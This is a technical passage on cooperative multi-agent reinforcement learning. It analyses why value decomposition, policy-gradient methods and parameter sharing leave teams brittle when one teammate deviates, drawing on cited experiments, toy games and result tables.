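Value decomposition is only partly responsible for this loss. No decentralised agent observes its teammates' current actions when it acts, so part of the loss comes from ignoring information the agents will never have. In the Weighted QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues note that the monotonic restriction doesn't rule out any deterministic policy, since every such policy is the best choice under some monotonic team value.

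A QMIX agent's learned values would prevent it from adapting to its partner's current action even if the two did not have to act simultaneously. If the agent could see that action and use the mixing network, it would still choose the same action as before, by the two-line proof. In the one-step game, an agent trained to play action 1 would still play it after seeing its partner play action 2, and would lose 12. With an accurate payoff table, it would switch to action 2 and lose nothing.

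Monotonic mixing still allows a decentralised agent to react to a teammate's action one step late. $Q_i$ depends on the agent's history, so it can rank actions differently depending on whether its partner has behaved normally or oddly. In StarCraft, agents also observe the last actions of allies within sight. QMIX's structure can therefore represent the rule from the earlier ten-round game, where a teammate copies its partner after the first mismatch.

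Whether an agent learns such a rule depends on the data, and ordinary training contains almost no deviations long enough to teach it.

The monotonic restriction explains less of this brittleness than the attention it gets in the literature suggests. It can make a team learn the wrong joint action, and it leaves the team value uninformative about a deviation in progress. But agents keep responding badly to a deviating teammate mainly because of the partners they trained with and a learning target that assumes teammates will behave well.

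### Unequal weights and heavier exploration

More exploration during training would be the natural remedy if narrow data are the problem, but it works badly with QMIX. QMIX fits one monotonic function to every joint action in its replay buffer. Extra exploration fills the buffer with poor joint actions, and fitting these can make the function less accurate for the good ones. The 2020 Weighted QMIX paper calls QMIX "particularly brittle" in this situation.

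Rashid and colleagues tested this by reducing the rate of random actions from 100% to 5% over a million steps instead of the usual 50,000. On two of the easier StarCraft maps, 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, their weighted versions of QMIX clearly beat the original under the longer schedule. On a map with 24 agents a side, QMIX failed under the longer schedule, while the weighted versions solved the map under both. These tests concern what the team learned from noisy data, and no agent deviated after training.

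Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing but gives some errors more weight than others. One version gives full weight to the joint action it estimates to be best and a smaller weight $\alpha$ to the rest. The other gives full weight to any joint action whose value the current fit underestimates, and $\alpha$ to the rest. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with a small enough $\alpha$, an idealised form of either version ranks the best joint action first in any game, including the one with 8 and −12. Weighted QMIX also trains a second, unrestricted network for the team value. The training target uses this network's value for the joint action that the monotonic network ranks highest.

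The method gets the right joint action by giving less weight to the others, which include almost every case in which a teammate deviates. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates for low-weight joint actions are likely to be less accurate. The method also doesn't help consistently in ordinary play. On the corridor map, only the original QMIX with the longer exploration schedule won any battles until Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture of the unrestricted network.

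### Richer decompositions

QTRAN drops the structural restriction on the joint value, which it learns with its own network alongside the separate values $Q_i$. Its losses push the sum of the separate values to equal the joint value at the agents' preferred joint action, and to be at least as high as the joint value everywhere else. An extra term corrects this comparison when the agents' observations leave part of the state hidden. The sum can be inaccurate as long as it is highest at the joint action with the highest joint value.

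On the 8 and −12 game, QTRAN's joint network recovered the payoffs almost exactly, and both agents chose action 1. One agent's separate values for the three actions were 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25. If its partner switches to action 2, the joint network's values are −12 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. But the joint network is used only during training, so the agent relies on its separate values and still chooses action 1.

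QTRAN's advantage in small games also did not carry over to larger ones. Enforcing its conditions exactly would require optimising over all joint actions, so the algorithm only approximates them with penalties. Rashid and colleagues found that it did not do well on the StarCraft map 3s5z and learned far more slowly than QMIX on 2s3z. Amato adds that QTRAN's proofs show only that it satisfies IGM, although readers have taken it to represent every team value compatible with IGM.

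QPLEX does cover that whole class. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, write each agent's value as its best value plus an *advantage* $A_i$, which is zero for its preferred action and at most zero for any other. The team value is then

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = V_{tot}(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

QPLEX is flexible because its weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the joint action. In the one-step game, let $V_{tot} = 8$, and let each agent's advantage be 0 for action 1 and −1 for actions 2 and 3. If only one agent leaves action 1, a weight of 20 gives $8 - 20 = -12$. If both leave it, weights of 4 each give $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. The team value now matches all nine payoffs exactly, so action 1 is no longer the best reply to action 2.

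The two-line proof therefore fails for QPLEX's team value, but the agents are no better off when a partner deviates. Wang and colleagues remove the whole joint component for execution, and each agent follows $Q_i$, which ranks action 1 first. QPLEX and QTRAN also keep a target in which every agent takes its best next action. Richer values do not guarantee good play even when no partner deviates. The Weighted QMIX paper tests these methods on a predator-prey task with eight agents, where the team loses 2 points when an agent tries to catch prey alone. It reports that QPLEX failed to learn the task although its joint values were unrestricted, while QTRAN and both weighted versions of QMIX solved it.

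QTRAN and QPLEX avoid the errors that come from forcing the team value into a sum or a monotonic mix of the agents' values. Their agents still depend on a cooperating partner, because the knowledge that would help is in a network they do not have when they act.

### Planning for a worse environment

The more recent *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* trains a team for the worst environment within a chosen distance of the training environment. It adapts IGM so that each agent's cautious choice matches the team's, and does this for VDN, QMIX and QTRAN.

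In one version, the next situation is, with probability $\rho$, as bad as it could possibly be. Assuming that the worst situation is worth nothing, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma (1-\rho) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}').$$

The maximum over all the agents' next actions remains, and the only change is that the future counts for less, exactly as if the discount factor were smaller. For the runner at the shut gate, waiting is now worth $9(1-\rho)$, so the runner takes the long way once $\rho$ exceeds one third.

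A teammate that acts strangely on a share $\rho$ of its steps affects what happens next roughly as the method assumes, although the method still counts the immediate reward of the planned action. Modeling a teammate that has changed permanently would require $\rho = 1$, which would remove all future value from the target.

The experiments are evidence that value decomposition can cope with a changed environment, but they did not include a deviating teammate. Most of them simulated the heating and cooling of buildings, with teams trained in one climate or season and run in another. When climate and season both changed, ordinary VDN teams had an average normalised return of 0.440. Robust VDN teams had 0.627, using a second version of the method that limits how far all the transition probabilities can move. QMIX gained less, from 0.478 to 0.520, which is within the variation between runs. In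 StarCraft, the change was random noise in the observed positions of enemies on the map 3s_vs_5z.

### Policy gradients on the permutation game

Policy gradient methods don't need to decompose the joint value, because each agent already has its own policy network and any joint value is used only to train it. If decomposing values caused brittleness, these methods should be less brittle. The clearest comparison is in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which studies the *permutation game*. Each of $N$ agents picks a number from 1 to $N$, and the team earns 1 if all the numbers differ and 0 otherwise.

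With two agents, the right pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Fu and colleagues proved that no method satisfying IGM can represent these payoffs. If the first agent's values favour 1 over 2, (2, 1) cannot be among the best pairs. If neither agent's values favour either number, all four pairs must be equally good. QPLEX can represent every team value compatible with IGM, but it failed to fit the game, as did VDN and QMIX, because the game lies outside that class.

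A team can earn the full reward in the permutation game even though a monotonic value function can't represent the payoffs, because the closest monotonic fit still ranks a correct pair of actions first. Rashid and colleagues worked out this fit for the equivalent game in which the agents must match. In the permutation game, it gives 1 to one correct pair and 1/3 to the other three pairs. The other convention, which would also earn the full reward, therefore gets the same learned value as a collision.

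Fu and colleagues also proved that policy gradients with a separate policy for each agent reach one of the right pairs. Which pair they reach depends on the starting weights. This method produces no false estimate of the other convention, but each agent still learns to choose only one number. If one agent switches, its partner continues as before and the team earns 0. As with QMIX, this loss is avoidable, because a partner that knew of the switch could have restored the full reward.

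Policy gradients have the same problem in the 8 and −12 game. An agent that compares its actions against a partner playing action 1 with probability $c$ finds the same gap as VDN, $32c - 12$. If both agents start with uniform policies, this gap is negative, so both move away from action 1.

In *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) found a way to represent every convention at once with an *auto-regressive* policy, in which the agents choose in order and each one observes the choices of those before it. In the four-player game, this policy learned all 24 right arrangements, while separate policies learned only one. On a StarCraft map with two marines against a Zealot, it produced marines that stood still and took turns attacking.

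A policy that has learned all 24 arrangements can also adjust to some deviations. If the first player picks an unusual number, the other three fill in the rest, but if the last player does, nobody is left to adjust. However, the policy needs every agent to learn its predecessors' choices over a perfect channel before it acts, and decentralised execution is meant to avoid such communication.

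## How shared parameters spread one weakness

*Parameter sharing* means using one neural network for several or all agents. It is separate from the choice of training algorithm, and is common in implementations of QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO. Every agent that uses the network has the same learned weaknesses, so if the network responds poorly to a deviating teammate, the whole team could respond poorly too.

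### One network for several agents

Agents that share weights can still act differently because each one feeds its own local history into the network. Two marines in different places, for example, usually get different outputs. But two agents with the same history get the same action probabilities. To let such agents differ, experimenters often add an *agent identifier* to the input, usually a row of zeros with a single one in the position of the agent's number. The network can then learn that agent 3 should go left in a situation where agent 4 should go right.

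Parameter sharing is popular because it makes better use of experience. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that sharing effectively multiplies the size of the training batch by the number of matching agents. When ten marines play one step, a shared network gets ten examples, whereas ten separate networks get one each. Sharing also leaves far fewer weights to train.

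Sharing parameters can greatly improve ordinary play. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares MAPPO with and without sharing on ten StarCraft maps. On MMM2, a hard map with three types of unit, the median win rate was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without. On 6h_vs_8z it was 88.3% with sharing and 11.4% without, while on the easy map 2s3z both versions won nearly every battle. So comparing the two kinds of team on a hard map when one member deviates means comparing a strong team with a weak one.

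### Four teammates, one mistake

Suppose one of five marines deviates, and each teammate has a 0.1 probability of having learned a bad response to this deviation. If the four teammates' errors are independent, all four respond badly with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. If they share one network and receive the same input, they all respond well or all respond badly, so the probability is 0.1, a thousand times higher.

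On average, 0.4 teammates respond badly whether or not the team shares parameters. Sharing changes only how the errors cluster, and whether that hurts the team depends on how many good responses it needs.

| Good responses needed from the four teammates | Chance of success, independent errors | Chance of success, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.99% | 90% |
| At least 2 | 99.63% | 90% |
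| At least 3 | 94.77% | 90% |
| All 4 | 65.61% | 90% |

Identical errors are much worse than independent ones when one alert marine can rescue the battle, but they are better when a single bad response ruins it, because they leave the whole squad right 90% of the time. Sharing parameters is therefore most dangerous in teams with more members than they need, which could otherwise have coped with a deviating teammate.

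The factor of a thousand is an upper limit because real teams lie between the two cases. Teammates usually observe different things. In SMAC, a marine within range of the deviator sees it walk away, but a marine out of range doesn't. The same network may then wrongly make the first marine follow the deviator and correctly make the second hold its position. An identifier also makes the inputs differ, although the network may have learned to ignore it in situations that training rarely produced.

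Agents that share a policy still make random errors independently. If the policy picks a bad action 10% of the time, each agent samples its own action, so four agents with identical inputs all pick the bad one with probability 0.0001, just as they would with separate networks. Their errors coincide only when the network ranks the wrong action above the right one. This is a greater risk for value-based agents such as QMIX's, which always take their highest-valued action after training.

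Separate networks also make correlated errors, because they learn from the same episodes and the same team reward and so lack practice in the same situations. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) points out that networks with different weights can behave the same, so it measures diversity by comparing the agents' action distributions for the same observations. In an experiment in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), two agents with separate networks learned to behave almost identically for as long as the task gave them no reason to differ.

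A little common error is enough to outweigh the independent part. Suppose that in a share $s$ of cases all four teammates are right or wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are independent. All four then fail with probability

$$0.1s + 0.0001(1-s).$$

The risk is about 0.0011 at $s = 0.01$, eleven times the independent figure, and about 0.02 at $s = 0.2$. Separate networks trained on the same narrow episodes could easily have an $s$ around 0.2, in which case sharing parameters would raise the risk at most fivefold.

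### Partners that are always copies

With full sharing, an agent's partners in every training episode are copies of its own current policy, so any update to the agent changes its partners in the same way. In the three-action game, two agents with separate networks can start out preferring different actions, one action 1 and the other action 2, and then have to resolve the difference. Agents that share a network always have the same preference, so they never train with a partner that prefers the other convention.

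Sharing parameters probably makes conventions form faster, but it isn't necessary for them, since the agents in Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game developed rigid habits without sharing weights. Agents with separate networks don't get varied partners either. Each one trains with the same few teammates throughout, and they all adapt to one another.

Parameter sharing could even help a team cover for a lost member, because the one network has practised every member's job. In the two-button grid, a network that controls both agents has learned to walk to both buttons. But unless training includes crashed partners, nothing teaches the working agent to go on to the other button after it has touched its own.

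### Roles that need different behaviour

The best-known argument against parameter sharing comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HAPPO and HATRPO algorithms. Its example is a one-step game in which an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.

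Agents with their own policies can earn 1 every time. If they share a policy and have nothing to tell them apart, they must all choose 1 with the same probability $p$. The best they can do is

$$\max_p\; 2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n},$$

at $p = 1/2$, when every agent flips a coin. Two agents earn 0.5 on average, four earn 0.125 and ten earn about 0.002. The shortfall grows exponentially with the size of the team. An identifier would remove it completely, because the network could learn to output 0 for the first half of the agents and 1 for the rest.

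Identifiers don't always work well in practice. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, 2021) tested them in a particle task where each agent must reach the landmark of its own colour but can't see that colour. Without identifiers, a shared network sent every agent to a compromise position among the landmarks. Identifiers gave the network all the information it needed, but returns still dropped sharply with only three colours. Enlarging the network as colours were added did not solve the problem. Christianos and colleagues concluded that the agents' updates interfere with one another, so learning what one agent needs partly erases what another has learned.

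One solution, *selective parameter sharing*, sorts the agents into groups before training and gives each group its own network. The agents first act at random while the algorithm records what happens. One network turns each agent's ID number into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses that list, along with the agent's observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward. The list improves the predictions only by capturing how the agent's situation differs from the others', so similar agents end up with similar lists. A standard clustering method then groups the agents by their lists.

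| Task (higher is better) | Separate networks | One network | One network with identifiers | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 30 agents, 5 uneven groups | −388 | −1,339 | −723 | −379 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| StarCraft map MMM2 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks did well where rewards were frequent but failed in the warehouse, where a robot earns a reward only when it delivers the right shelf. Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing parameters helped there by pooling the few rewards the robots found.

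Later work refined the idea with mixed results. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, assign each type of agent its own region within one shared network, which adds no weights. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that identifiers helped on two smaller StarCraft maps but not on a map with 27 marines or on MMM2, where they had helped Christianos and colleagues. Selective sharing beat full sharing on only one of the four maps.

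Selective sharing would not help the squad of five marines either. It groups agents by their abilities and rewards, so identical units end up in one group and share all their parameters. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate identical agents that should take on different roles. They also did not test it with a deviating partner.

Robots that share a network can still divide the work if each one infers its role from what it observes, but the division then depends on accurate observations. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that when trained policies were moved from simulation to real robots, noise disrupted the team with a shared network, while the robots with separate networks performed as well as in simulation.

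The other experiment is from the 2024 study of behavioural diversity. Two agents of different sizes had to pass through two gaps, and partway through training one gap became too narrow for the larger agent. Agents with separate networks learned to send the larger one through the wider gap, but agents sharing a network could not. When the experimenters later narrowed the gap again, the performance of the agents with separate networks did not drop, while the shared team did as badly as before. Both experiments suggest that a shared network makes roles more fragile. But the disruptions were noise and a changed obstacle, and the agents in the second experiment had already trained with the narrowed gap. A teammate that abandons its role is a different problem, because the others then have to change their own roles.

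### Sharing across 82,620 experiments

The largest comparison of shared and separate networks under disturbance comes from a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which tested MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks. They began with a default configuration and changed one of 15 settings at a time, such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration or whether agents share weights. They trained each of the 34 resulting variants with five random seeds.

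Li and colleagues then froze each team and scored it in 27 ways. One score, which they call cooperation, came from normal play. Thirteen scores, which they call robustness, came from play under a disturbance. Six of these disturbances affected observations, six affected actions and one affected the environment. The last 13 scores, which they call resilience, measured how well the team recovers when it starts from the state a disturbance has left behind and everyone behaves normally again. Across all seeds, tasks and variants, this gives 82,620 scores.

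Sharing parameters often reduced all three. A paired t-test comparing matched results with and without sharing gave $t(161) = 7.01$, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was below 0.001. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing makes it harder for agents to learn features specific to their own position, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when something disturbs the other agents.

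The test is weaker evidence about brittleness than the size of $t$ suggests. It pools the three kinds of score, and the robustness score is the return a team earns during the disturbance. A team that is worse at the task in general will usually score lower on that too. Since sharing also reduced cooperation, some or all of the lost robustness could be due to lower skill at the task.

A test with 161 degrees of freedom has 162 pairs, which is what 18 tasks, three algorithms and three kinds of score would give. These pairs are not independent, because the three scores come from the same trained teams. According to the study's appendix, HAPPO also does not support parameter sharing, so it is unclear what HAPPO's pairs would contain.

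Li and colleagues checked the result on more familiar tasks with MAPPO, this time in normal play only.

| Task | Return with sharing | Return with separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 3m | 18.62 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 28.74 | 25.21 |
| Simple Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 |
| Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.40 |
| Simulated ant, 4 agents | 12,256 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah, 6 agents | 19,273 | 28,280 |

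Sharing parameters helped the StarCraft units, made almost no difference to the particle agents, and hurt the robots whose joints do different jobs. Kuba and colleagues had similarly judged in 2021 that sharing was sufficient for the StarCraft benchmark SMAC but that robots with varied body parts needed separate policies.

Despite the overall result, Li and colleagues recommend sharing parameters among homogeneous agents and using separate networks for the rest. They base this on a further analysis of the best combination of settings for each task, in which sharing helped, mainly in traffic control. They attribute the benefit to the traffic agents being alike, but elsewhere in the study they list traffic among the environments where agents differ and need distinct strategies. The traffic tasks are therefore weak support for the recommendation, though the StarCraft results make it plausible.

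### One disturbed agent or many

The study also found that the link between scores in normal play and scores under disturbance weakened steadily as the damage increased. This trend was strong, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. For disturbed actions, which are the closest match to a deviating teammate, the trend was weak (0.37) and not statistically significant, largely because MADDPG teams held up well when one member's actions changed. Without MADDPG, the correlation rose to 0.69.

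Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO agents become more predictable as they improve. MADDPG agents would therefore still be practising with slightly erratic partners at the end of training. The study did not isolate this cause, but the explanation fits the earlier argument that agents learn little about their partners' mistakes once they become rare.

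Teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent also did not necessarily cope with a large disturbance to a single agent. Li and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as uncorrelated, but their test shows only that correlations between the two groups of disturbances differ significantly from correlations within each group. Either way, testing a team with a little noise added to every agent is a poor substitute for testing it with one badly behaved agent.

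More exploration improved the combined scores of MAPPO and HAPPO, with $t(107) = 6.64$. For MADDPG, the effect depended on the task. Li and colleagues warn that too much noise can push a good policy into situations where it does badly, so they recommend high exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO and a moderate amount for MADDPG. In their analysis of combined settings, the largest entropy bonus was associated with better robustness but worse cooperation.

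Exploration and parameter sharing may also interact. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines value-based agents that share one network and concludes that tuning exploration alone can't make them robust. The paper shows why the result for MAPPO and HAPPO may not extend to value-based methods, but it doesn't contradict that result, because its agents can have conflicting incentives, unlike a team with a single reward.

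Robustness and resilience kept changing after cooperation had levelled off, which also supports the idea that ordinary training leaves behaviour under disturbance largely undetermined. Saving the version of each team with the best combined score, instead of the last version, raised robustness by 13.6% on average and cooperation by only 2.9%. Part of the gain arises because the same measures were used to choose the version and to evaluate it.

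The study includes no value decomposition method, so it can't show how sharing parameters affects QMIX agents, which are the most likely to make identical errors because they always choose the highest-valued action. In the study's main description, the test of a single agent's actions mixes in another policy only 20% of the time, and a partner that noisy caused no avoidable loss in the three-action game. An appendix instead describes the learned worst-case policy as taking over the agent completely, which would be a much harsher test. The results don't show which version was used.

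### Measured effects and inferred ones

Many studies have measured how parameter sharing affects return in normal play, and the direction of the effect depends on the task. Far fewer have measured how it affects robustness. Li and colleagues compared teams with shared and separate parameters under disturbance but did not match them for skill, while the robot experiments disturbed observations or obstacles. None of these studies put the same lasting deviator into shared and separate teams that were equally good in normal play, or counted how many teammates responded badly at once. The claim that sharing spreads one weakness through a team is therefore mostly an inference from how a shared network works.

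Li and colleagues explain their results partly by claiming that training beside copies makes agents vulnerable. They cite the game by Kuba and colleagues in support, but that game is about how much return a team can earn. With four agents, the team with shared parameters, whose members each flip a coin, earns 0.125. If one member then always plays 1, the other three produce the only matching pattern with probability $1/2^3$, so the team still earns 0.125. Four agents with separate policies earn 1, but they earn 0 if one of them switches its action. Sharing parameters greatly lowers the return in this game, but only the team with separate policies does worse when a member deviates.

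## Testing the explanations by changing the training

Each proposed cause of brittleness implies that a particular change in training should reduce it. If a centralised critic makes agents respond badly to a deviating teammate, agents trained with local critics should respond better. If the cause is lack of practice with such teammates, a team that trains with misbehaving members should lose less performance when one of them misbehaves after training.

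A change in training that fixes the failure may not show what caused it, because the change can make up for a weakness that came from somewhere else. The features that researchers left unchanged are often more informative. If a team keeps its centralised critic and shared network but stops responding badly to a deviating teammate, then neither feature was enough to cause the failure.

### Taking away the centralised critic

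Agents do not use the critic after training, so it can affect their behaviour only through the policies they learned with it. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of team in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In both, each agent acts on its own history. In one, each agent has a local critic that estimates the return from that agent's history and action. In the other, a centralised critic uses the histories and actions of the whole team. They proved that once the critics have converged, both teams receive the same policy gradient on average.

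With two agents $i$ and $j$, the centralised critic converges to the true value $Q(h_i, a_i, h_j, a_j)$ of each combination of histories and actions. The local critic converges to the average of that value over everything the teammate might have observed and done:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{h_j}\sum_{a_j} P(h_j, a_j \mid h_i)\; Q(h_i, a_i, h_j, a_j).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the teammate has history $h_j$ and takes action $a_j$ when agent $i$'s history is $h_i$. Agent $i$'s policy cannot depend on its teammate's history or current action, so its updates average over them with either critic. With a local critic, this averaging happens before each update, while with a centralised critic it happens over many updates.

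Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and earn the best payoff, 11, if both choose action 1. An agent that chooses action 1 gets −30 if its partner chooses action 2 and 0 if its partner chooses action 3. Against a partner that acts at random, a local critic values action 1 at about −6.3. A centralised critic learns that the best pair is worth 11, but the agent's updates use 11, −30 and 0 equally often, which also average about −6.3. Both critics therefore push the agents away from the best action. The centralised critic's values are also noisier, with a standard deviation of about 17, while the local critic gives the same value every time. Lyu and colleagues proved that, with converged critics, a centralised critic makes the updates more variable. In their experiments on common tasks, local critics often did better.

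The same averaging removes any protection against a deviating teammate. Suppose the partner in the earlier three-action game, with its payoffs of 2, −2 and 1, plays action 1 in 99% of rounds and action 2 in the rest. A centralised critic can learn that the right reply to action 2 is action 2. But the agent chooses without seeing its partner's action, so its updates average 1.96 for action 1 and −1.96 for action 2, the same as with a local critic. The agent does not have the critic after training, so it cannot use what the critic learned about replying to a deviating partner.

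The theorem assumes that the critics have converged, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. It covers only critics that use histories, while many standard implementations use the simulator's true state instead. It also does not cover VDN or QMIX. Their learning target differs from that of independent Q-learning, so the theorem does not undermine the example of the runner who waits too long at the shut gate.

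Experiments with independent learners fit the theorem. Agents without a centralised critic formed rigid habits in Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game and incompatible conventions in Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi runs, so a centralised critic is not necessary for this kind of brittleness. However, these agents still learned together from shared episodes, so removing the critic did not remove co-adaptation.

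### Different algorithms, similar falls

A direct test would put the same deviating member into IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX teams that perform equally well in normal play, and compare the avoidable loss. Two studies cover parts of this test. In the 2025 study with 82,620 scores, MADDPG teams coped better than MAPPO and HAPPO teams when one member's actions changed. All three algorithms train with centralised critics, so something else must explain the difference.

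*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared MAPPO with QMIX but changed the opponents instead of a teammate. Each SMAX team trained against 3, 10 or 30 opponent configurations, each pairing a scripted strategy with a starting distance, and then played against new ones. The win rates are averages over five tasks, with eight training runs per task.

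| Opponent configurations in training | MAPPO, familiar | MAPPO, unfamiliar | QMIX, familiar | QMIX, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 58.3% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 52.2% | 23.4% |

When the opponents were unfamiliar, QMIX lost more points than MAPPO with 10 configurations (41.5 against 34) and fewer with 30 (28.8 against 36.3). Averaged over all the settings, the two lost about the same amount. If value decomposition made agents much worse at handling unfamiliar behaviour, QMIX should have lost more throughout. This is only indirect evidence about teammates, since the unfamiliar agents were opponents. The comparison also has no independent learner, so it cannot show what centralisation contributes.

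### Rotating the teammates

Another way to test the explanations is to keep the learning algorithm fixed and change the teammates an agent trains with. LeRoy and Kolb (2025) did this in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, using the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC), where two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too.

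LeRoy and Kolb trained three policies for each agent, one each with PPO, DQN (a value-based method) and A2C (an actor-critic method, like PPO). At the start of every training episode, they picked one policy per agent at random, so a PPO policy could meet 27 combinations of teammates. The comparison team used ordinary IPPO, where each agent always trained with the same three partners. In each test episode, one agent followed a policy trained beforehand with a fourth algorithm, DDQN.

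| Training method | Mean reward, usual partners | Mean reward, one DDQN partner |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125.06 (141.62) | 129.38 (153.70) |
| Rotating partners | 153.38 (157.39) | 174.52 (180.29) |
| PPO with shared networks | −4.20 (24.71) | 6.00 (35.93) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations. The IPPO team did not do worse with the unfamiliar partner, and LeRoy and Kolb conclude that it had learned to play the game and not just to play with its teammates. They suggest that training with partners who keep changing as they learn already stops an agent from settling into an arbitrary habit.

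That explanation does not fit the results from the Prediction Game and Hanabi, where partners also kept changing but independent learners still became dependent on one another's habits. The task is a likelier reason. A HeMAC drone does not need an agreed signal from an observer, because the target becomes visible. The targets also bounce unpredictably, so a team cannot succeed with a memorised routine. Tessera and colleagues likewise attributed rigid habits more to task design than to the algorithms.

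Noise in HeMAC also makes real changes in average reward hard to detect. If each average came from 100 episodes, a real fall would have to exceed about 40 points, a third of the IPPO team's normal reward, to stand out clearly. The overlapping standard deviations don't show that rotation had no benefit, although LeRoy and Kolb read them that way. A standard deviation measures how much episodes vary, not how uncertain the average is. With about 110 independent episodes per average, the 45-point gap between the two methods would reach the usual threshold for significance. Part of that gap is general skill, since the rotating team, which trained for three times as many steps in total, also scored 28 points more with its usual partners.

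Rotation is also a weaker treatment than it looks, because all twelve policies learned together and could still adapt to one another. The DDQN partner used an algorithm closely related to DQN, which was already in the pool. The shared-network team never learned the task, so its low score with the new partner does not show whether it was brittle.

### Random actions from every member

The SMAX study includes a test that more closely resembles having a misbehaving teammate. It introduces LEICA, a version of MAPPO that gives agents an extra reward for actions likely to influence how the opponents behave later. LEICA and ordinary MAPPO trained against the same ten opponent configurations. The test then independently replaced each agent's action with a random valid one on 10%, 20% or 40% of steps.

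| Actions replaced | LEICA, familiar opponents | MAPPO, familiar opponents | LEICA, unfamiliar opponents | MAPPO, unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

LEICA's advantage against familiar opponents shrank from 22.4 points without noise to 8.2 points at 10% noise, and was almost gone at 40%. Its agents had learned to handle new opponents better, but they did not lose less when their own side became erratic. The figures without noise come from a separate evaluation, so small differences between rows mean little.

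The test does not separate losses that a better policy could avoid from losses that the noise makes unavoidable. When each marine in a squad of five acts at random on 10% of steps, at least one does so on 41% of steps, so even a perfect squad would win less often. The noise also affects every marine briefly, whereas the Stalker that Lin and colleagues hijacked misbehaved throughout the battle while its teammates worked normally.

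### Practising with a hostile member

Li and colleagues' Byzantine experiments exposed agents to sustained deviation during training, which ordinary exploration almost never does, since it rarely produces even ten odd actions in a row by a single agent. All agents cooperated in half the training episodes. In the other half, one randomly chosen agent followed a hostile policy from the first step to the last, and that policy kept learning to do more damage. In a team of four, each agent therefore had a hostile teammate in 37.5% of all episodes.

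In the gate game, the runner's incentive to learn the long way, $6(1-p)$, shrank as the gatekeeper became more reliable. Under Li and colleagues' schedule, a two-agent team would have a hostile gatekeeper in a quarter of its episodes. The incentive would then never fall below $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, however reliable the normal gatekeeper became, and the runner would lose nothing in normal play.

In the three-action game, the same practice has a price. An agent that is itself behaving normally would face a hostile partner in a third of its episodes. If it keeps playing action 1 and the hostile partner answers with action 2, it averages

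$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which is less than the 1 it can guarantee with action 3. Training would push it towards the safe action, and the team would earn half as much whenever both members are normal.

To avoid this, agents have to work out what kind of partner they have. Li and colleagues added a belief network to MAPPO that estimates who is hostile and feeds that estimate into the policy. The network is trained on the correct answers, which are available because the algorithm itself chooses which agent to make hostile. Here, shared information in training helps the agents cope with a deviating teammate.

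The rest of the method is ordinary MAPPO, including its centralised critic and shared network. The resulting teams did as well under attack in the other two test environments as on 4m_vs_3m, where their return was near the maximum. One of those two was a matching game over 100 rounds, in which a hostile partner can hold the team to 50 points. The new team scored close to 50, so nearly all of its loss to the attacker was unavoidable. Neither a centralised critic nor a shared network is therefore enough to make a team brittle.

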